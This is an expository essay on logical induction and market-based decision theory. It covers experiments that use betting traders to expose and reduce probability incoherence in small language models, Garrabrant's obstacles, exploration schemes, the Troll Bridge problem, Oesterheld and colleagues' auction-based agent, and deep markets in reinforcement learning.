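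| Model | Median profit within a format | Mean profit across two formats | Claims with a cross-format profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.024 | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.000 | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.0001 | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.019 | 0.070 | 7.5% |

Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to abandon the project if the median profit within a format was below 0.05 for every model, and it was. The larger profits across formats came from a later look at the same data. The smallest model's mean profit of 0.15 implies that its two answers to the same question differed by about 30 percentage points on average. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities and people's ages, but its median profits on mountain heights and river lengths were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum.

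More parameters may not fix this. Dragonevskiy considers a body of text by two authors who disagree about a claim and tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a higher probability in one style than in the other, because the style is evidence about who is writing. A trader can profit from the difference no matter how large the model is. This would explain the gaps between formats, but the experiment doesn't show that it causes them.

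### Training against the trader

Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions while penalising it for the best trader's profit. On new claims, the median profit from bets on negations was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained on the facts alone. But two of the four runs collapsed. The model can avoid the penalty by giving every claim 50%, or by giving extreme answers that agree with one another but no longer match the truth, and both happened.

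A logical inductor couldn't settle into either state, because its traders also profit when proofs come in. The traders in this experiment profit only from contradictions between prices, so they can't make money from a model that is certain of a falsehood and equally certain that its negation is false.

The next version therefore added a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims whose truth was known, which did part of what a deductive process does for a logical inductor. Eight of ten runs now met the stability standard. The mean profit across formats was 0.041, compared with 0.116 after training on the facts alone, and accuracy on new factual questions was slightly higher, at 85% against 83%. In a further test, the accuracy penalty without the trader didn't reduce the profit across formats, so that improvement came from the trader. At 7 billion parameters, one run in four collapsed with the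 same settings. Four exploratory runs with adjusted settings all stayed stable.

In another experiment on finding good traders, Dragonevskiy replaced the exact trader with a small neural network that had to divide its stake among four genuine bets and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit. Its only inputs were the prices and superficial features of the wording. It learned to put about 75% of its stake on genuine bets, up from about half at the start. This replaces exhaustive search with learning, but it falls far short of inventing a theory, because somebody had already written all eight bets.

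The low profits within formats were partly misleading. Dragonevskiy later measured how confident the models were, on a scale from 0 for a fifty-fifty answer to 1 for complete certainty. The 7-billion-parameter model scored close to 1 on almost every kind of claim, so some of its apparent coherence was consistent overconfidence. SmolLM3 was much more confident about real things than about fictional ones, as it should have been.

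These experiments show that a few simple bets can expose contradictions in a model's probabilities, and that training against those bets can reduce the contradictions. They don't test whether a small learner can predict the results of slow proofs before the proofs finish, because the claims aren't settled over time and the traders never have to wait for their bets to pay out.

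## Can an agent act well on the patterns it has learned?

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but doesn't choose actions. Garrabrant and colleagues list this among its drawbacks, and add that it doesn't "think about what to think about". LIA works through every sentence its traders bet on, whether or not an agent needs the answer.

A logical inductor's prices could still help an agent decide. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program that plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against another program whose code it can read. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. An agent with a logical inductor wouldn't have to wait for a proof. The inductor might price "the opponent will cooperate" at 85 cents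 while the search for a proof was still running.

But the agent can't decide what to do from that price alone. It has to compare what would happen if it cooperated and if it defected, and it will do only one of the two.

### Bets that never settle

An agent can choose badly even between $5 and $10 if it uses the obvious method, which is to take the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Garrabrant (2017) shows how in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*.

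Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5, which is correct, and that the agent will get nothing if it takes the $10, which is false. The other traders have too little money to move the market's estimates much, so the agent takes the $5. The bet about the $10 then lapses, because it applied only if the agent took the $10. The trader has lost nothing and can make the same bets in every later round.

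A trader can build such a conditional bet from ordinary shares. Let φ be "the agent takes the $10" and ψ be "the agent receives $10". To bet against ψ given φ at a conditional price of 1 cent, the trader sells one share of "φ and ψ" and buys a hundredth of a share of φ. These trades cost nothing in total. If the agent takes the $5, all the shares are worthless. The trader would lose 99 cents if the agent took the $10, but the agent never does.

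Traders who know the truth can't profit either, because their bets lapse too. Garrabrant concludes that some logical inductors lead this agent to take the $5 forever. In a reply to Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat points out that this case can be fixed, because the agent could prove what each action pays and the market's prices could be made to agree with the proof. The problem remains when the agent has to learn the payoffs from experience.

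### Assuming something false

The agent is a program, so once it has taken the $5, it can be proved that "the agent takes the $10" is false. In ordinary logic a false assumption implies everything, so "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is as true as "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10".

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) asks which laws of logic an agent should give up when it reasons from a contradictory assumption about its own choice, and doubts that there is a satisfactory answer. It suggests that a theory of logical uncertainty might help. Logical induction, introduced a year later, helps only partly. Until the deductive process refutes an assumption, traders who bet on its consequences risk real losses. After that, the assumption's price goes to zero, and any probability conditional on it becomes a ratio of two prices that both approach zero. Garrabrant and colleagues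 leave open whether logical inductors have good beliefs about such cases.

The consequences of an unlikely action are hard to estimate, even if the action hasn't been ruled out. *Musings on Exploration* notes that errors in conditional estimates grow as the condition becomes less likely. If φ costs 1 cent, an error of a tenth of a cent in the price of "φ and ψ" changes the probability of ψ given φ by 10 percentage points.

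### Trying actions on purpose

A common remedy is to force the agent to explore, for example by taking any action that the market gives less than a 1% probability of being taken. The market's price for an action then affects whether the agent takes it, much as with the sentences about their own prices. If the probability that the agent takes the $10 falls below 1%, the agent takes it. The trader who bet that the $10 pays nothing then loses money repeatedly, until it can no longer keep the estimate low. Garrabrant finds that this agent learns to take the $10 in all but about 1% of rounds.

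The agent can also explore less and less. *density zero exploration* works out how quickly the rate may fall. If the chance of exploring halves every round, the expected number of explorations over all time is finite, and a rich enough trader may survive them. A chance of 1/n on round n is better, because it goes to zero while the expected number of explorations grows without limit. But a trader could then interfere only on rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where the expected total is

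1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

The solution is to give each efficiently computable infinite set of rounds X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. The agent then explores on the kth round of X with probability at least p(X)/k. The probability of exploring still goes to zero, but no efficient trader can pick out an infinite set of rounds on which the agent explores too little.

A more basic problem with exploration is that some actions can't be undone. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* observes that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world. Exploring less often only delays this. *Musings on Exploration* gives the example of flying downward when close to the ground.

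An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring, because taking an action at random may not have the same consequences as being known to choose it. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent receives the money it takes plus $100 times the market's probability that it will take the $5. With 1% exploration, an agent that habitually takes the $5 gets about $5 + $99 = $104 a round, while one that habitually takes the $10 gets about $10 + $1 = $11. But the market's probability is already fixed within any one round, so taking the $10 always pays $5 more. The agent learns this from exploring, so it habitually takes the $10 and gets about $11 a round.

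The Troll Bridge problem exploits the same gap. An agent gets 1 for crossing a bridge and 0.5 for staying put, but if it crosses in order to explore, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. The agent may learn never to cross, even though crossing deliberately would be safe. *Musings on Exploration* argues that this test is unfair, since a troll could be designed against almost any method of experimenting, and that the real objection is irreversible actions.

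*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent experiment only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. The agent could refuse experiments it thought too dangerous, but it might also avoid a harmless action forever because it wrongly believed the action was harmful. A guarantee of learning would need some assumption that the environment contains no traps.

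Garrabrant's second obstacle would remain even if the agent knew exactly what each action leads to. Suppose the agent sees the result of a coin toss and then takes $5 or $10. After heads, it also receives $100 times a predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 after tails. An agent that takes the $10 after heads and the $5 after tails earns $110 after heads and $5 after tails, an average of $57.50. But once the agent has seen tails, it has no reason to give up the extra $5, so it always takes the $10 and averages $10. A Bayesian could go back to its starting beliefs and choose a policy for both results. Garrabrant knew of no way to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from updating a fixed prior.

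### Promises and tests

Oesterheld and colleagues' theory of bounded inductive rationality defines a reward only for the action the agent takes, so it doesn't need to specify what reward an untaken action would have brought. In round t, the agent's estimate is eₜ, the reward it receives is rₜ, and the reward a hypothesis promises for the action it recommends is hₜ, all between 0 and 1.

The agent's estimates must not be too high on average, which means that for every margin ε > 0, from some round on,

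(e₁ + … + e_T)/T ≤ (r₁ + … + r_T)/T + ε.

The agent **rejects** a hypothesis in round t if hₜ > eₜ. It may do so finitely many times for no reason. To keep rejecting a hypothesis forever, it must also keep testing it, which means taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record is

the sum of (rₜ − hₜ) over all test rounds so far,

and this must go to minus infinity along the rounds in which the agent rejects it. Oesterheld and colleagues summarise this as testing every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, although the definition requires no tests of a hypothesis that eventually stops promising more than the agent's estimate.

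In the choice between $5 and $10, let the rewards be 0.5 and 1. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" is always correct, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be 1. Because its estimates can't be too high on average, its average reward must approach 1, so it must take the $10 in almost every round. A false hypothesis that the $10 gives no reward can't prevent this, because another hypothesis can still predict a higher reward for the same action.

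### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it predicts or its entire balance, whichever is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance every round, such as 1/(t × i²) dollars for hypothesis i in round t. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity, but the average amount handed out per round goes to zero.

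Suppose one option pays 50 cents and the other pays 80. Hypothesis A, first on the list, recommends the 50-cent option and promises 90 cents. Hypothesis B, second on the list, recommends the 80-cent option and promises 80 cents. Both accounts start empty, and A wins the tie in the first round. Amounts are in cents, rounded.

| Round | A's money | B's money | A's bid | B's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
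| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 25 | 90 | 25 | A | 50 |
| 7 | 95 | 61 | 90 | 61 | A | 50 |
| 8 | 69 | 65 | 69 | 65 | A | 50 |
| 9 | 63 | 68 | 63 | 68 | B | 80 |
| 10 | 74 | 83 | 74 | 80 | B | 80 |
| 11 | 84 | 85 | 84 | 80 | A | 50 |
| 12 | 59 | 88 | 59 | 80 | B | 80 |

From round 2 to round 7, A pays 90 cents each time for a reward of 50. Its allowances can't cover these losses for long, and B wins in round 9. A then saves enough allowance to win round 11, overpays again, and has to save again. It next wins in rounds 15, 21 and 29. The gaps keep growing because the allowances shrink, and A wins fewer than 50 of the first million rounds. The agent never stops testing A, but it almost always takes the 80-cent option. This resembles exploration at a falling rate, except that the timing depends on how badly A has done.

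The same bookkeeping proves that the auction works in general. No account that starts at zero can go below zero, so the winners can't overpay by more than the allowances they have received. Averaged over all rounds, those allowances shrink to zero, so the agent's estimates can't stay too high on average. If the agent rejects a hypothesis, the hypothesis must have had less money than it promised, which is at most $1. Its total allowance grows without limit, so it must have lost nearly all of that money by delivering less than it promised.

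The agent needs only slightly more computation than its hypotheses, because the auction can admit new hypotheses arbitrarily slowly. It can't use the same amount, because some hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise $1. The agent would never test this hypothesis, yet would reject it whenever the agent's own estimate was below $1.

### Lotteries and digits of pi

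Suppose a fast method can find an option in each round that is guaranteed to give at least some known reward if the agent takes it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those guaranteed amounts. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises the guaranteed amount, much as in the choice between $5 and $10.

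Similar results hold for lotteries. If one option is a random lottery whose average payoff is efficiently computable, the agent learns to earn at least that average, with probability 1. The lottery can also be pseudorandom. For example, the agent might choose between a guaranteed sum and a bet that pays $1 if the binary digit of pi at position 2ᵗ is a 1. One hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 49 cents. If the digits are unpredictable, it earns 50 cents per test on average, so its record rises by about a cent each time and the agent can't keep rejecting it. Another hypothesis recommends the guaranteed sum and promises exactly that sum. Together with hypotheses that promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on for the bet, this second hypothesis forces the agent to bet when the guaranteed sum is below 50 cents and to take the sum when it is above.

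The digits have to be unpredictable to anything with the agent's computing power, because the agent decides when to test. If its tests happened to fall mostly on zeros, a good hypothesis would seem to overestimate the rewards.

Promises also prevent some unfair comparisons between policies. Suppose the agent always picks one of several numbers and receives that amount. One policy takes the largest number, and a worse one takes the smallest number above 0.5, if there is one. If the agent tries the better policy only on the choice between 0.2 and 0.4, it earns 0.4. If it tries the worse one only on the choice between 0.6 and 0.9, it earns 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. The agent avoids this mistake by comparing each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that round.

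Another way to make the tests fair would be to choose them at random, which many learning algorithms do to minimise regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it could have earned from other options. Oesterheld and colleagues object that an agent can have low regret and still earn little. Let p be the probability that the agent takes the first of two options. The first pays 25 + 50p cents, and the second pays 25p cents more than the first. An agent that always takes the first earns 75 cents, but its regret is 25 cents because the second would have paid a dollar. An agent that always takes the second earns only 25 cents but has no regret.

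### When two such agents meet

The agent's environment may contain another learner of the same kind. For example, the two might play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 75 cents and mutual defection pays each 25 cents. A player who defects against a cooperator gets $1, and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting guarantees a player at least 25 cents, which is the most that any single action can guarantee.

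Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, the name in game theory for a result saying that many different outcomes are possible. For any mix of outcomes that gives each player more, on average, than it could guarantee itself with a single action, some pair of agents that meet the criterion will play a mix as close to it as one likes. Conversely, if the hypotheses include at least the simple constant ones, each agent's long-run average payoff will be no lower than what it could guarantee itself with a single action.

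To get cooperation, let both agents cooperate in 98% of rounds and always estimate 70 cents. They earn at least 73.5 cents on average, so the estimates aren't too high. They use the remaining rounds to test hypotheses that predict more than 70 cents, and whenever one agent runs a test, the other defects. The hypothesis "defect and get $1" then earns only 25 cents on each test. Each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 75 cents, and the agent may reject it forever.

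This is an interesting way to reach cooperation, but it also shows how little the criterion implies about untaken actions. In an ordinary round the other agent cooperates, so one would naturally say that an agent who defected would have received $1. The tests never reveal this because they take place only when the other agent defects. The theory permits such tests because it doesn't specify a reward for actions that nobody took. The result for pseudorandom lotteries rules out a similar bias by assuming that the payoffs can't be predicted from the choice of test rounds.

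The theorem also doesn't predict cooperation between agents that different people designed separately. It shows that suitable agents exist, and outcomes close to mutual defection are possible too.

### A narrower guarantee than prices give

A logical inductor has to price every sentence, and traders can correct prices that are too high or too low. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent estimates only the reward of the option it takes. Hypotheses push this estimate up and disappointing rewards push it down, but nothing prevents it from staying too low, as the 70-cent estimates do. The estimates also don't have to fit together as prices do under Limit Coherence. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger criterion could require them to. They also conjecture that one could build agents that meet the original criterion by combining logical inductors with pseudorandom choices.

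In return, their theory gives a guarantee about rewards that a logical inductor's prices alone can't provide. But the guarantee covers only the reward in the current round, not a decision's effect on later rounds, so it doesn't solve the problem of irreversible actions. Suppose a hypothesis recommends pressing a button and promises $1. Pressing the button does pay $1, but it also reduces every later reward to zero. An agent that presses it can still meet the criterion, because its estimates will fall to zero and every hypothesis that promises more will fail its tests.

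### Paying for earlier steps

Markets can also reward actions whose benefits come later. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) discusses this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over a series of steps. In what the paper calls a deep market, small programs bid at each step for the right to act. The winner pays the previous owner of that right, acts, collects any reward, and sells the right to the next program.

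For example, suppose opening a door earns 80 cents but requires a key. One program pays 60 cents for the right to act and fetches the key, but fetching it earns no reward. A second program then pays the first 75 cents for the right to act, opens the door and collects the 80 cents. The first program makes 15 cents and the second makes 5. In Oesterheld and colleagues' auction, the first program would have earned nothing for fetching the key.

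The idea is much older than logical induction. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh trace it to Holland's "bucket brigade" and Baum's Hayek machine. They cite a later proof that a version with a different auction has an equilibrium that produces the best overall policy. They also propose a "wide market", which divides the world into separate goods. Each program values only the goods it uses, much as LIA's small traders bet on only a few sentences. But finding prices that balance such a market is often intractable, and they assume a procedure that does it. Proving that an equilibrium exists also doesn't show that the programs will learn to reach it.

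*Economy of Minds* (2026) bounds how much an agent can lose by auctioning the right to act at each step. If each bid is within β of the true long-term value of letting that bidder act, the winner is at most 2β worse than the best available bidder. These losses add up over the steps, so with bids accurate to 1 cent, a ten-step task loses at most 20 cents. The bound assumes that the bids are accurate. Bidders can learn the value of fetching a key by fetching it many times, but they can't learn how bad an irreversible mistake is that way.
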